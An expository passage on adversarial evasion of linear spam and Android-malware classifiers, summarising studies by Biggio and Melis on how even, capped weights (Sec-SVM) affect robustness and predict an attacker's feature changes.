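Biggio and colleagues compared logistic regression with a linear SVM in their 2014 study of classifier security. They used 10,000 emails for training and the next 10,000 for testing, and tested each method with dictionaries of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Their attacker knew the weights and went through the words in descending order of absolute weight, inserting absent words that had negative weights and disguising present words that had positive weights.

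Without an attack, the eight models performed almost equally well. After 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the model, every spam message got through. Before that point, the logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the other seven at every number of changes. A larger dictionary lets a model spread its weight over more words, so this result is consistent with the reasoning about evenness. However, the experiment varied the dictionary and the training method and did not isolate the effect of evenness. It does show that accuracy on ordinary email is a poor guide to how well a linear filter will resist an attacker who reads its coefficients.

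### Capping the weights in Drebin

Melis and colleagues ran the most detailed test of evenness, comparing five classifiers on two collections of Android apps. The Drebin collection has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract collection has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Four classifiers were linear (a standard SVM, a logistic regression, a ridge regression and Sec-SVM), and the fifth was a nonlinear SVM.

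Sec-SVM is an SVM trained with a lower and an upper limit on each weight, both set by the defender. This has much the same effect as penalising the largest weight. Melis and colleagues tried caps of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and usually settled on 0.25. With that cap, adding a feature can lower an app's score by at most 0.25, so an attacker must add at least 20 features to bring a score of 5 down to 0, whatever the attacker knows.

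The team modified 1,000 malicious apps to evade each model. The attacker had full knowledge of the model but could only add features. Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the other models when there was no attack, but the attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to evade it.

Melis and colleagues then tested whether a defender could use evenness to identify which apps were easiest to disguise. For each app, they calculated the evenness of the contributions w_j x_j and compared it with the model's robustness on that app. Their robustness score is e^(−loss), averaged over attacks of increasing size. With the log loss, e^(−loss) is the probability the model assigns to the true class.

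For logistic regression, the Pearson correlation between evenness and robustness on the Drebin apps was 0.63 with the older measure and 0.71 with the newer one. On the Tesseract apps, it was 0.40 and 0.49. Evenness thus accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in robustness between the Drebin apps and 16 to 24 per cent between the Tesseract apps. The table gives the correlations for all four linear models with the older measure.

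| Model | Drebin apps | Tesseract apps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The link is weaker for every model on the newer apps, and it nearly disappears for ridge regression. All the Tesseract p-values are below 0.01 according to the paper's text, but its table lists the one for ridge regression only as below 0.1.

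Melis and colleagues also tried the gradient alone in place of the contributions and concluded that it gives no reliable information about robustness. This conclusion is too strong for the linear models. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same for every app, so the evenness of the gradient is also the same for every app and its correlation with any other quantity is undefined. Evenness can still help to compare two models, and Sec-SVM is designed to make the weights more even by capping them.

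It is less obvious why the evenness of contributions should matter to this attacker, because an unaltered app's contributions come only from features it already has, which the attacker cannot remove. The starting score may explain this. An app with many moderately suspicious features would have even contributions and a high score, so it would need more additions. If so, the score would be a better predictor than evenness. A defender with a linear model can calculate directly how many additions each app needs, so evenness saves more work with nonlinear models, where simulating attacks is slow.

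### What even weights do to the forecast

Training against an L∞ attacker makes the coefficients more useful for predicting which features that attacker will change. Many features get a weight of zero, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them. Training against an L1 attacker makes the coefficients less useful for predicting its choices, because the largest weights become closer together or equal.

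Melis and colleagues show this for one malicious app that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Under the nonlinear SVM, the ten largest contributions ranged from 3.5 to 10.4 per cent of the total. Under Sec-SVM, they ranged only from 3.39 to 3.51 per cent, so close that a slightly different training set could easily change the ranking of those ten features.

The same happens to the features the attacker can add. Suppose an app has a score of 4.9, and 60 absent features have weights at the cap of −0.25. The coefficients predict that the attacker needs exactly 20 additions, but any 20 of the 60 will do. If the attacker picks at random, each feature has a one-in-three chance of being used. In practice the attacker will probably add the features that take the least effort, and as the weights become more even, smaller differences in effort are enough to determine which feature goes first.
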